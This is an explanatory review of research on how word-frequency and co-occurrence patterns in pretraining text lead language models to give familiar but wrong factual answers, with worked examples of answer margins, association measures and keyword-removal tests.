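# Pretraining-frequency shortcuts in language models: how familiar associations mislead factual answers and how removing keywords exposes them

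## What a frequency shortcut is

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. Some phrases in that writing appear with one name far more often than with another, and the model learns these associations. It takes a frequency shortcut when it answers a question from a familiar association and ignores a detail in the question that rules the answer out.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the question asks for the name of a musician who has ties to the label Warner Bros. Records and "was not associated with the act All-Stars". The two possible answers, Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, both have ties to the label. The model picks Clapton, but the correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton had a connection with the band and Stewart, according to the paper, had none.

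A question's entities are the people, places, works and organisations that it is about or that could answer it. The two that matter here are Clapton and Stewart. A keyword is a word or short phrase in the question that can favour one candidate, and the suspected keyword here is "Warner Bros. Records". The diagnostic evidence is the part of the question that logically separates the right candidate from the wrong one, in this case the remark about the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that the training text may tie the label to Clapton so much more strongly than to Stewart that this association outweighs the remark about the band. For this question, they report neither the two names' scores nor a separate check of what the model knew about the band.

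### Ignorance and unused knowledge

The missing check matters because a model that had never learned of Clapton's link with the All-Stars would give the same wrong answer. The link is obscure enough that even a person who knew a good deal about British blues could get the question wrong. The All-Stars were a short-lived London blues group of the 1960s. Clapton taped some instrumentals with Jimmy Page in 1965, and many later releases of those tapes carry the name Immediate All-Stars. Stewart sang in another band with several former members of the All-Stars.

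Researchers call a fluent, plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination, and these errors have quite different causes. One cause is ignorance of facts that are too rare in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. A birthday can't be predicted from other facts about a person, so a model can only guess when the date barely appears in its training text. According to their analysis, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model fresh from training on it should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

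If the model has learned who played with the All-Stars, the Clapton error is of a different kind, because the model has every fact it needs and fails to apply one of them. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) built a procedure for telling this kind of error from one caused by a missing fact. They had each model answer a question six times, once by always taking the most likely next token and five times with some randomness. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the fact as unknown to the model. If it appeared all six times, they counted it as known, and they set aside the cases in between. They then asked the questions about known facts again with a different lead-in.

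With the lead-ins added, three models of seven to nine billion parameters wrongly answered 4 to 24 per cent of the questions they had just answered correctly six times out of six. Lead-ins that contained false answers produced the highest error rates, but one that only asked for factual and precise answers still produced errors on 4 to 12 per cent. A further instruction to be accurate corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the lead-in, but never more than about 3 per cent of the errors on unknown facts. This is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of error are distinct. Simhi and colleagues varied only the lead-in, not the question, so these results don't test the effect of misleading keywords.

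All of these questions are closed-book, meaning the model gets no reference text and has to supply the facts from its training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also uses closed-book questions, and it pairs each main question with short separate questions about the facts that decide it. A main question is probe-known when the model answered its short questions correctly. The shortcut account tries to explain errors on probe-known questions, which are hard to attribute to ignorance. Three researchers, including Tong, worked on both this paper and *When the Wrong Key Wins*, so the two papers are not independent support for each other.

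### From training text to association

Most of what a model has learned about either musician comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The training text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations, and uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

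This procedure rewards whatever improves the prediction, and a rough association often does. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) gives an example from the pretraining text of the open model OLMo-2-13B, where a few of 215 countries and territories appear very often, most appear far less, and the number of mentions correlates with land area (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model would do quite well at picking the larger of two countries by naming the one that appeared more often in its training text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls this reliance on superficial patterns shortcut learning, and its examples include single keywords and the word "not". This reliance can cause errors on questions that depart from the usual pattern, such as one that mentions a band in order to exclude its members.

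A model can also learn that two names appear together without learning what connects them. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on ordinary narrative text tended to learn which words appear together more than the fact that connects them. This was enough for simple questions, but the models did poorly on tasks that required reasoning from the fact. The experiments taught new facts to models that had already finished pretraining, so the results apply to pretraining only by analogy.

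*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) has a compact formula for the error that can result. Suppose a question contains two conditions, A and B, and y is the continuation that the model produces. Overshadowing is the case in which

$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A),$$

so that the answer comes out much as it would if B were not there. With the label as A and the remark about the All-Stars as B, this is the Clapton error. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) brings in popularity. Two groups of training statements share some words and differ in others, and one group is more common. A prompt with the shared words and the distinguishing words of the rarer group then draws the answer that belongs to the common group.

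The formula describes the mistake but does not identify its cause. The near-equality would also hold for a model that had never come across the All-Stars, because B would give that model no information. Ruling this out requires a separate check of whether the model knows the facts.

### Three quantities behind the word "frequency"

The simplest measure is how often an entity appears in the training text. Another is co-occurrence, the number of times two terms appear in the same stretch of text, usually a sentence, chunk or document. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tracks both counts up to a given training step, so that they reflect the text the model had been trained on by then. Neither count alone measures how strongly a keyword favours one entity over a rival, which requires comparing the two entities.

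Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corpus mentions Clapton 100,000 times, 2,000 of them near "Warner Bros. Records", and Stewart 120,000 times, 500 of them near the label. Stewart appears more often overall, but Clapton appears near the label four times as often as Stewart does. Adjusting for overall frequency raises that ratio to 4.8 to 1, since the label accompanies 2 per cent of Clapton's mentions and about 0.42 per cent of Stewart's. A model that relied on overall frequency would lean towards Stewart, while one that relied on association with the keyword would lean towards Clapton.

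A binding is a learned association that makes a keyword favour one entity over another, even when the keyword is true of both. Because a binding is a property of the trained model and the counts describe only the text, a lopsided count is a reason to expect a binding but doesn't measure one.

A result from Hu and colleagues shows why the distinction is needed. Their questions ask a model to choose between two similar scientists, and they scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. In all eight model settings, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would predict. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort got 8.2 per cent of those questions wrong and 13.5 per cent of the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut depends on particular attributes,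 such as an award or an institution. The result is evidence against a simple preference for fame, but weaker evidence for their explanation, because Wikipedia data is only a stand-in for training text and they did not measure pretraining frequencies.

An answer's frequency can matter even when the subject's fame does not. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) tested how well models retained knowledge of capital cities when they were compressed or otherwise damaged. A country's popularity made no difference once the analysis controlled for the frequency of its capital. When a damaged model named a wrong capital from the test set, that capital was more frequent than the right one in 62 to 100 per cent of cases, though only 2 to 11 per cent of wrong answers were other capitals from the set. Co-occurrence counts can be unreliable, however. In the same study,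 the pairs Italy–Rome and Bulgaria–Sofia had a count of zero, although each capital appears millions of times in the text.

### Scoring two candidate answers

To see how far a model leans towards Clapton, researchers need more than the name it prints. They feed it the question followed by each candidate name in turn, and read off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the name. The probability of the whole name is the product of these. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so, as *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, points out, a ranking by raw probability can heavily favour answers with fewer tokens. The usual remedy is to take the logarithm of each token's probability and average. For a question x and an answer y of n tokens, the length-normalised log-likelihood is

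$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token of the answer and y<sub><t</sub> stands for the answer tokens before it. The result is never above zero, and a value nearer to zero means a likelier answer.

The answer margin is the difference between two such scores. With y<sub>w</sub> for the wrong candidate and y<sub>r</sub> for the right one, the wrong-minus-right margin is

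$$m(x) = \ell(y_w \mid x) - \ell(y_r \mid x),$$

and it is positive when the model leans towards the wrong name. Tong and colleagues use this version to study keywords. For detecting errors they subtract the score of the alternative from the score of the answer the model chose, because a detector cannot know in advance which answer is right. The two versions agree when the model is wrong and have opposite signs when it is right.

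Here is the calculation for the two musicians, again with invented probabilities and with natural logarithms.

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Whole name | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Clapton (wrong) | Eric 0.40, Clap 0.50, ton 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.572 |
| Rod Stewart (right) | Rod 0.25, Stewart 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.805 |

The wrong-minus-right margin is −0.572 − (−0.805) = +0.233, which favours Clapton, but the probability of the whole name slightly favours Stewart. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces answers back to training data, undoes the logarithm to get a typical probability per token. On that scale, Clapton would score 0.565 and Stewart 0.447.

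Averaging has its own fault, because a nearly certain token, such as "ton" after "Clap", pulls the average up. Suppose the model's vocabulary had "Clapton" as a single token with probability 0.45. The whole name would still have a probability of 0.18, but its average would now run over two tokens and come to −0.857. The margin would be −0.053, in favour of Stewart, only because the name divides in a different place. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports the same problem with verbs. After the early stages of training, two-token singular forms always had a higher average than their one-token plurals, and the paper describes the correction as too strong. A fixed bias like this cancels out when researchers compare the margin for the same two names before and after a change to the question, but it remains in any single margin, so a small one deserves little trust.

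A margin also mixes the effect of the question with how common each name is in general. Averaging over tokens does not correct for this, but *OLMES* describes another correction that accounts for how likely each answer is without the question. Margins also require token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. This is one reason research with margins relies so heavily on models whose weights anyone can download.

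A detector uses measurements such as these to score how likely each answer is to be correct. AUROC, a common measure of detector performance, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Tong and colleagues use a probability model to explain why a language model follows the wrong association in the Clapton example, even though the question contains the fact that rules it out. In their probability model, an unobserved cue called the latent key selects the answer. To show that the language model followed the wrong association, they blank out a keyword in the question and measure how much the margin changes.

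## Training-text counts and factual recall

Counts of names in the training text show which associations a model could have learned. Researchers can make these counts only for open corpora, which are collections of training text that anyone can download. Most researchers in this area study which facts a model can recall at all, and only some study why it gives a familiar name instead of the right one.

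### Counting names in a corpus

The simplest way to count mentions of an entity is to search the text for its name as a string of characters. Scanning a whole corpus for every name takes too long, so researchers first build an index. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, indexed Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus released alongside the open OLMo models. The index cut the time to look up 100 names from 20 hours to 20 minutes. Because many entities have several names, they searched for every alias listed for each one in a public database and added up the counts.

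String matching cannot tell apart things that share a name. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Buffalo", which could be a city, an animal or a football team. String matching also misses words such as "the team" and "he" that refer to an entity without naming it. Counts that include aliases capture more mentions, but also more false ones. In a test on 1,000 entities, Gottesman and colleagues measured precision, the share of retrieved passages that mentioned the right entity. As they retrieved more passages, precision fell to 84 per cent for an exact search on the main name, and to 27 per cent for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases.

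Entity linking distinguishes between entities that share a name. A program uses the words around each mention to match it to one entry in a database. This is slow, and the program makes mistakes. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to link the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text.

Entity linking still misses pronouns and descriptions, so Gottesman and colleagues added coreference resolution, which can identify "the team" as the Buffalo Bills, for example. They also used the links added by Wikipedia's editors. Precision stayed above 97 per cent, as judged by a language model. The combined method found more correct passages than string searches did for 66 to 80 per cent of entities. They have applied it only to English Wikipedia, which is much smaller than a modern training corpus.

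*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* keeps running counts up to each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and counts variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States" together. The more detailed index in *LMEnt* gives the training step at which the model was trained on each passage.

Co-occurrence counts also depend on how close together two names must appear. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted co-occurrences within whole documents to save computation, so two names at opposite ends of a long page count as much as two in one sentence. None of these methods records how the names are related, so a sentence denying that Stewart ever played with the All-Stars would still add one to the pair's count.

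### Early findings on recall

Kandpal and colleagues called a document relevant to a question if it contained both the question's main entity and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, that means any document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They checked 300 such documents by hand. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something useful. The other 40 per cent contained nothing useful.

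Even with this noisy measure, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose on one set of trivia questions from 25 per cent at about ten relevant documents to over 55 per cent at about 10,000. Counts of the question's entity alone, or of the answer alone, also correlated with accuracy. But among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy.

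To test whether questions about rare things are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human answers to another set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is weaker evidence against that idea than it looks, because the people answering had the background text in front of them and didn't have to answer from memory.

Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents and barely changed on those that had lost few. The second model had about 30 per cent less training text, which made it slightly worse in general, but that would not explain why accuracy fell most for the best-documented facts. So documents about a fact help a model recall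 it. The experiment is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because it removed support for right answers without adding support for wrong ones.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of training-text counts, because linking entities across a whole corpus took too much computation and the training text of GPT-3, one of their models, was not public. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from database entries of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Within a type, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and answering correctly ranged from roughly 0.1 for a small open model to roughly 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3.

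The larger models of that time outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a six-billion-parameter model scored 15 per cent and GPT-3 scored 19 per cent.

Accuracy also depended on the type of question. Models often answered questions about countries and sports correctly, even when the subject was obscure. Mallen and colleagues suspect the models were guessing, since a person's name can hint at their nationality and "red" is a likely answer to a question about colour. Correct answers to such questions therefore don't show that a model had learned the fact.

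### When the more common companion wins

Kang and Choi looked at which wrong answers models gave, so their study is closer to the Clapton error. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "The capital of Canada is" with Toronto because Toronto appears alongside Canada more often than Ottawa does. They also list real errors by GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J chose Google, which appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, over the correct answer, Nokia, which appeared with it in 1,744. It also gave the musician Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19).

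In 38 per cent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer had a higher co-occurrence count with the subject than the right answer did. Kang and Choi also split the errors by how often the right answer appeared in documents about the subject. The share of errors in which the wrong answer had the higher count was zero where the right answer was in almost every such document, and 95 per cent where it was in almost none. They conclude that the bias towards high co-occurrence counts most harms recall of rare facts.

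Much of that slope follows from arithmetic, however. If the right answer hardly ever appears near the subject, almost any other plausible answer will have a higher count, even one picked at random, whereas no other answer can have a higher count if the right one appears in every document about the subject. A fairer test would compare the model's wrong answers with wrong answers drawn at random from the same list. Also, in 62 per cent of all the errors, the word the model chose appeared with the subject no more often than the right answer did.

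A result from the same study helps to explain why a model would learn the habit. Kang and Choi tested a rule that always picks the candidate with the highest co-occurrence count. When they limited the candidates to answers of the right kind, the rule got about 60 per cent of the facts right, roughly as many as GPT-J.

### Which facts a prompt can override

Gottesman and colleagues could measure co-occurrence more precisely because they trained their own models, with up to one billion parameters, on Wikipedia text they had annotated. The number of passages containing both a question's subject and its answer was the best predictor of PopQA accuracy they tested, ahead of separate counts for either one and page views. Their models answered about 7 per cent of all the questions correctly, but 66 per cent of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

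They then tested whether a statement in the prompt could override what a model had learned. For example, they wrote "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether the model continued with "Rome". At the first training checkpoint, this worked in 58 to 78 per cent of cases. Later in training, it worked best for facts whose subject and true answer had rarely appeared together in the training text, while strongly associated facts became hard to override.

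This only partly resembles the shortcut problem, because the prompt in this test was false and a model that ignores it answers correctly.

Gottesman and colleagues found that models accepted a false answer more readily when it had rarely appeared with the subject in the training text. This conflicts with the simple explanation that the more familiar association always has the advantage.

### The same fact in two orders

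A study by He and colleagues found that a model could accept the statement "Diego Maradona is Raul Maradona's brother", which puts the famous brother first, but reject "Raul Maradona is Diego Maradona's brother". They tested four relations that hold in both directions: marriage, siblings, twinned towns and shared borders. They counted a name as frequent if it appeared at least 100,000 times in the Dolma training corpus.

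The table shows their results for OLMo2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about the facts. It gives the percentage of true facts that the model accepted. In the last row, both names were frequent, so the columns there refer to the database's order and its reverse.

| Appearances of the rarer name | Spouses, frequent name first | Spouses, rare name first | Siblings, frequent name first | Siblings, rare name first |
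|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 78.6 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8 | 58.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2 | 66.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| Over 100,000 (both frequent) | 66.6 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 77.9 |

The gap is widest when one name is rare and disappears when both are common. Co-occurrence cannot explain it, since a pair of names has the same count in either order. He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that frequent names tend to be the subjects of sentences, so training text puts them first more often.

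The pattern does not hold in every case. For shared borders, OLMo2-32B had no significant gap in the rarest group, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 tended toward the opposite pattern.

One weakness of the method is that all the statements were true, so a model that answers "yes" more often when a famous name comes first would produce the same gap even with no better recall. The scoring was also generous, since He and colleagues tried up to 36 combinations of aliases and counted a fact as recognised if any one worked. Their counts came from Dolma, but *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* names a different mixture, OLMo-mix-1124, as the main source for the OLMo-2 models, so the counts may not exactly match the model's training text.

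### How the habit changes during training

That paper follows models through training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but the training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times, so a model that relies on frequency will choose France.

To find out what a language model relied on at each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to its choices. The three inputs were which name had appeared more often in the training text so far, which came first in the question, and which had the larger true value. They then removed each input in turn and measured how much worse the statistical model's predictions became.

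Early in training, name frequency best predicted the models' answers. Position became the best predictor later, and the true value last. In the first public checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, frequency was the strongest predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Eight of those asked for the smaller item of the pair, where picking the frequent name is usually wrong, so the early preference probably didn't come from partial knowledge of geography. The 32B model began to compare country areas properly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13B model after about a trillion. The 1B and 7B models never learned to, and mostly chose by position.

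In small models trained for the experiment, the frequency stage became much weaker when the researchers evened out how often each country appeared in the training text. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation, though choosing text to balance the counts also changes its subject matter. The paper makes no causal claim about the large models. The small models relied less on frequency late in training, but they were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent one.

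### Results that do not fit

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between how common a medical concept was and how often a model invented a code for it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to give the codes for medical concepts in hospital discharge summaries. Without a search tool, between 11 and 19 per cent of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition of the coding system. Rarer concepts drew slightly more invented codes, as expected, but the correlation was −0.0386, so frequency accounted for only about 0.15 per cent of the variation.

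This is good evidence that frequency does not govern every kind of hallucination, but weaker evidence against shortcuts. Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries rather than in the models' training text, where the same conditions may be common or rare for different reasons. They also counted only codes that did not exist. If a familiar association led a model to a real but wrong code, the closest parallel here to choosing Clapton over Stewart, the error would not be counted.

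In *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) put each PopQA question to Llama-2 models in ten wordings. Scores varied more across wordings when the question was about popular entities. Part of this difference may come from how variation is measured, because a model that fails an obscure question in all ten wordings scores zero every time and so shows no variation.

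The models also gave less attention to the words for the subject and the relation when the question was popular. Attention is a weight that governs how much one token influences the processing of another. Bajpai and colleagues infer that models tend to overlook parts of a familiar question. This evidence is only suggestive, because each popularity group had only 50 questions and the study did not test whether the lower weights caused any errors.

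### Counts as a warning of wrong answers

If models recall common facts better, a low count in the training text might indicate that an answer is wrong. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two RedPajama models and their 1.3-trillion-token training corpus. They counted how often short runs of tokens from each question and answer appeared in the corpus, then tested how well the counts separated right answers from wrong ones.

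For questions that the models had to answer from memory, counts from the question reached an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above guessing. The model's own average log-probability for its answer did better on every set of questions.

Combining training-text counts with the log-probability helped a little. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers to trivia questions, a small decision tree that used only the log-probability classified 77.3 per cent correctly, and adding counts raised this to 78.1 per cent. On a harder set, adding counts raised accuracy from 58.8 to 72.7 per cent, but this overstates their benefit, because a single cut-off on the log-probability had already reached 64.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also found that the counts helped to catch outputs in which the model had only repeated the label that opens each question, a formatting fault that has little to do with knowledge.

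Exact counts miss paraphrases. In the harder set, 44 per cent of the five-token sequences in the questions appeared nowhere in the corpus, although the questions were in ordinary English.

Shortcut errors pose a more basic problem for counts of this kind, because the counts measure how familiar the wording is and shortcut errors are made of familiar wording. "Eric Clapton" and "Warner Bros. Records" are both common phrases, so a detector that treated high counts as a sign of correctness would tend to accept the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test counts that compare how often the record label appears with each candidate.

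### What the correlations leave open

How often a person appears in training text is hard to separate from how famous they are. Well-known people have longer articles, more varied descriptions and more readers, and any of these could help a model independently of the number of mentions. Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of scientists also showed that fame does not predict errors in a simple way.

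A fact's age also affects its count. Nokia acquired Bell Labs only in 2016, so most of the laboratory's history, and much of the writing about it, predates Nokia's ownership. The low count for Nokia reflects the date of the sale, and an error on this question could come from outdated text as easily as from a strong association with Google. Some questions are also easier because models can guess the answer from the form of a name. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining addresses many of these doubts for recall, but showing that a frequent rival answer causes an error requires experiments that change the rival's frequency.

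Outsiders cannot make these counts for most commercial models, but counts from an open corpus are a reasonable substitute up to a point. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that ranking questions by number of relevant documents gave much the same order in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Counts from Wikidata, the database behind many question sets, are a much worse substitute. A study by He and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between an entity's count in Wikidata and its count in Dolma, an open corpus. A count of Clapton's appearances beside "Warner Bros. Records" in an open corpus would therefore be an informed guess about GPT-5.2's training text.

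## How a keyword becomes tied to an entity

Counts from the training text can suggest that a model ties a keyword to an entity, but researchers have to measure the tie by checking how the model's answers change when a keyword such as "Warner Bros. Records" appears in a question.

### Measuring an association

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, define the strength of the association between a fragment of a model's input and a fragment of its output. A fragment, which they call a subsequence, is any run of tokens in their original order, with or without gaps. For an input s, an output o, an input fragment s̃ and an output fragment õ, the association is

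$$\Psi(\tilde{o},\tilde{s}) = \log \frac{P(\tilde{o}\text{ in }o \mid \tilde{s}\text{ in }s)}{P(\tilde{o}\text{ in }o)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the output fragment when the input contains s̃, and the denominator is its probability over all inputs. The formula's value is zero when s̃ makes no difference and positive when s̃ makes the output fragment more likely. The formula extends pointwise mutual information, an older measure of how strongly two words are associated.

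Suppose, with invented counts, that a model answers a million questions about musicians, 500 of which mention the label.

| Musician | Named in all answers | Named when the question mentions the label | Ratio of the rates | Ψ (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clapton | 2,000 (0.2%) | 50 (10%) | 50 | 3.91 |
| Stewart | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10 (2%) | 20 | 3.00 |

The label makes both names more likely, but when a question mentions it, the model names Clapton five times as often as Stewart. A factor of 2.5 comes from the label's stronger association with Clapton, and the other factor of 2 comes from how much more often the model names Clapton overall. Ψ measures only the association. When Sun and colleagues compare a wrong answer with a right one by Ψ alone, they assume that the two are about equally common overall, which isn't true here.

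Nobody can calculate Ψ exactly, because that would require every input people might send. So Sun and colleagues estimate it from random variations of a prompt.

The researchers' main example uses the open model OLMo-7B and a text about a successful singer born in New York. The model named singers who were born elsewhere. One correct answer was Elvis Crespo, whose name starts with the same token as Elton John's, "El". Adding a sentence saying that the singer had never watched the Lion King made "Elton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for the film, but the singer not having watched it gives little reason to name him.

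The same thing could happen in the Clapton question. If the model associates "All-Stars" with Clapton and gives little weight to the "not" before it, the phrase that rules him out would make his name more likely. So the record label may not be the only misleading keyword in the question.

### How a network could store associations

Language models of this kind are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using information from the tokens before it. According to the informal version of a theorem by Sun and colleagues, the list for a token at layer l can be a weighted sum of codes for the fragments that end in that token, as long as each fragment is shorter than 2<sup>l</sup> tokens, which is 8 tokens at the third layer and 16 at the fourth. The codes are almost at right angles to one another, so a later layer can respond to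 one fragment with little interference from the others.

The last layer then gives every possible next token y a score:

$$f(s,y) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} \hat{\Psi}(y,\tilde{s})\,\omega(\tilde{s}).$$

Here Ψ̂ is the strength of the association in the model's weights, and ω is a scaling factor for the fragment. After "El", for example, the fragments "singer New York El" and "Lion King El" would each add to the scores of "ton" and "vis", and the model would choose the one with the larger total.

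The theorem is about what a transformer can represent, so it doesn't prove that training produces such codes. Ψ̂ and Ψ are different quantities, although both describe how strongly a fragment favours an output.

Sun and colleagues also add up Ψ for all the fragments in a prompt, assuming that the fragments are independent. This can't hold in general, because if two fragments each multiplied Clapton's probability of 0.2 per cent by 50, it would reach 500 per cent. They present this part of their account as intuition rather than rigorous proof.

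They have a further result on how training forms an association, for a simplified version of attention. The size of the training signal for a fragment and the token that follows it is at most proportional to

$$P(\tilde{s}) \times \left|\text{model's average prediction} - \text{true frequency}\right|,$$

where P(s̃) is the share of training examples that contain the fragment. A rare fragment therefore produces little correction even when the model's prediction is badly wrong. Since this is only an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee that a common fragment produces a large correction.

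Sun and colleagues compared OLMo-7B-Instruct with about 400 million documents from its training corpus. For each fragment that had triggered a false output, they calculated the share of documents containing the fragment that also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the model repeated the false output when the fragment appeared among other words. This is fairly strong evidence that the errors reflect patterns in the training text. However, it covers only pairs that had already produced an error, and a document of 4,096 tokens can easily contain two unrelated phrases.

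### Learning that words go together without learning the fact

A model may associate Clapton with a record label without having learned that he recorded for it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* separates these two kinds of learning by using facts about made-up places. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. These facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data.

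The researchers wrote two sets of training text. The narrative set stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings, while the referencing set conveyed it only indirectly. In an example with real places, a passage assigns different colours to London, Paris and Rome, including green for Paris, and then describes the capital of France as green. All three cities appear equally often with France, so a model can't pick out Paris from co-occurrence alone.

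After training, the researchers calculated two ratios:

$$\text{comparison} = \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{London} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}$$

$$\text{negation} = \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is not})}$$

A model that has learned the fact should have high comparison and negation ratios. One that has learned only which words go together should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio near 1, because "France" and "capital" favour "Paris" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Models trained on the narrative text showed the second pattern. Both ratios were high for models trained on the referencing text, so the failure was not a general inability to process "not".

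The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on questions about the facts.

| Task | Example | Narrative text (%) | Referencing text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four animals listed | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
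| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two steps | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

Part of the gain on multiple choice may come from practice with the format, since the referencing passages also list several candidates together. Format practice is a weaker explanation for the gain on two-step questions, which was the largest.

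A model could score perfectly on the short questions about the deciding facts by using co-occurrence alone, and the main question would then count as probe-known. The model might still fail to use those facts in a longer question because it never learned them in a usable form. An error on a probe-known question could therefore reflect shallow learning or a competing association.

### Where the two kinds of learning sit in the network

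To find out which layers held the new knowledge, the researchers restored a few layers at a time to their weights from before this training and retested the model. After narrative training, performance on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text the model had learned from. The researchers concluded that co-occurrence is stored mainly in the middle layers and factual associations in the lowest third.

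This led to a remedy they call active forgetting. They trained a model on the narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same text again. The idea is that the model can use co-occurrence to predict the training text almost perfectly, so further training does little to teach it the fact. Resetting the upper layers makes the text hard to predict again, so the lower layers keep learning.

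Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 58.2 to 71.3 per cent on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent on two-step questions. The gain was smaller with real text. After training on Wikipedia articles, accuracy on questions that combined several facts rose from 30.9 to 33.0 per cent.

Training only the lowest third of the layers brought no consistent benefit. The researchers think a model will learn co-occurrence in the lower layers if only those layers can change. If so, the split describes where training tends to put each kind of knowledge, but a layer's position does not reliably indicate which kind it holds.

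### Elon Musk in place of Elon Ganor

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) try to follow a misleading association through the layers of a model as it answers a single prompt. At each layer, they find the words that best match the model's internal state at the point where the answer will begin. They also replace words in the prompt to see which ones affect the result, and map the connections.

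One of their prompts describes Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur. In the final-layer map, the descriptions of his work cluster around "Musk", and the model gives "Elon Musk" a far higher probability than "Elon Ganor". The map covers only the final layer, so it doesn't show "Musk" overtaking "Ganor" across layers.

In one prompt, the word "river" makes it clear that "bank" means a riverbank. At layer 15, the map still centres on words such as "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27, it centres on words such as "money" and "finance", and the model answers using the wrong meaning.

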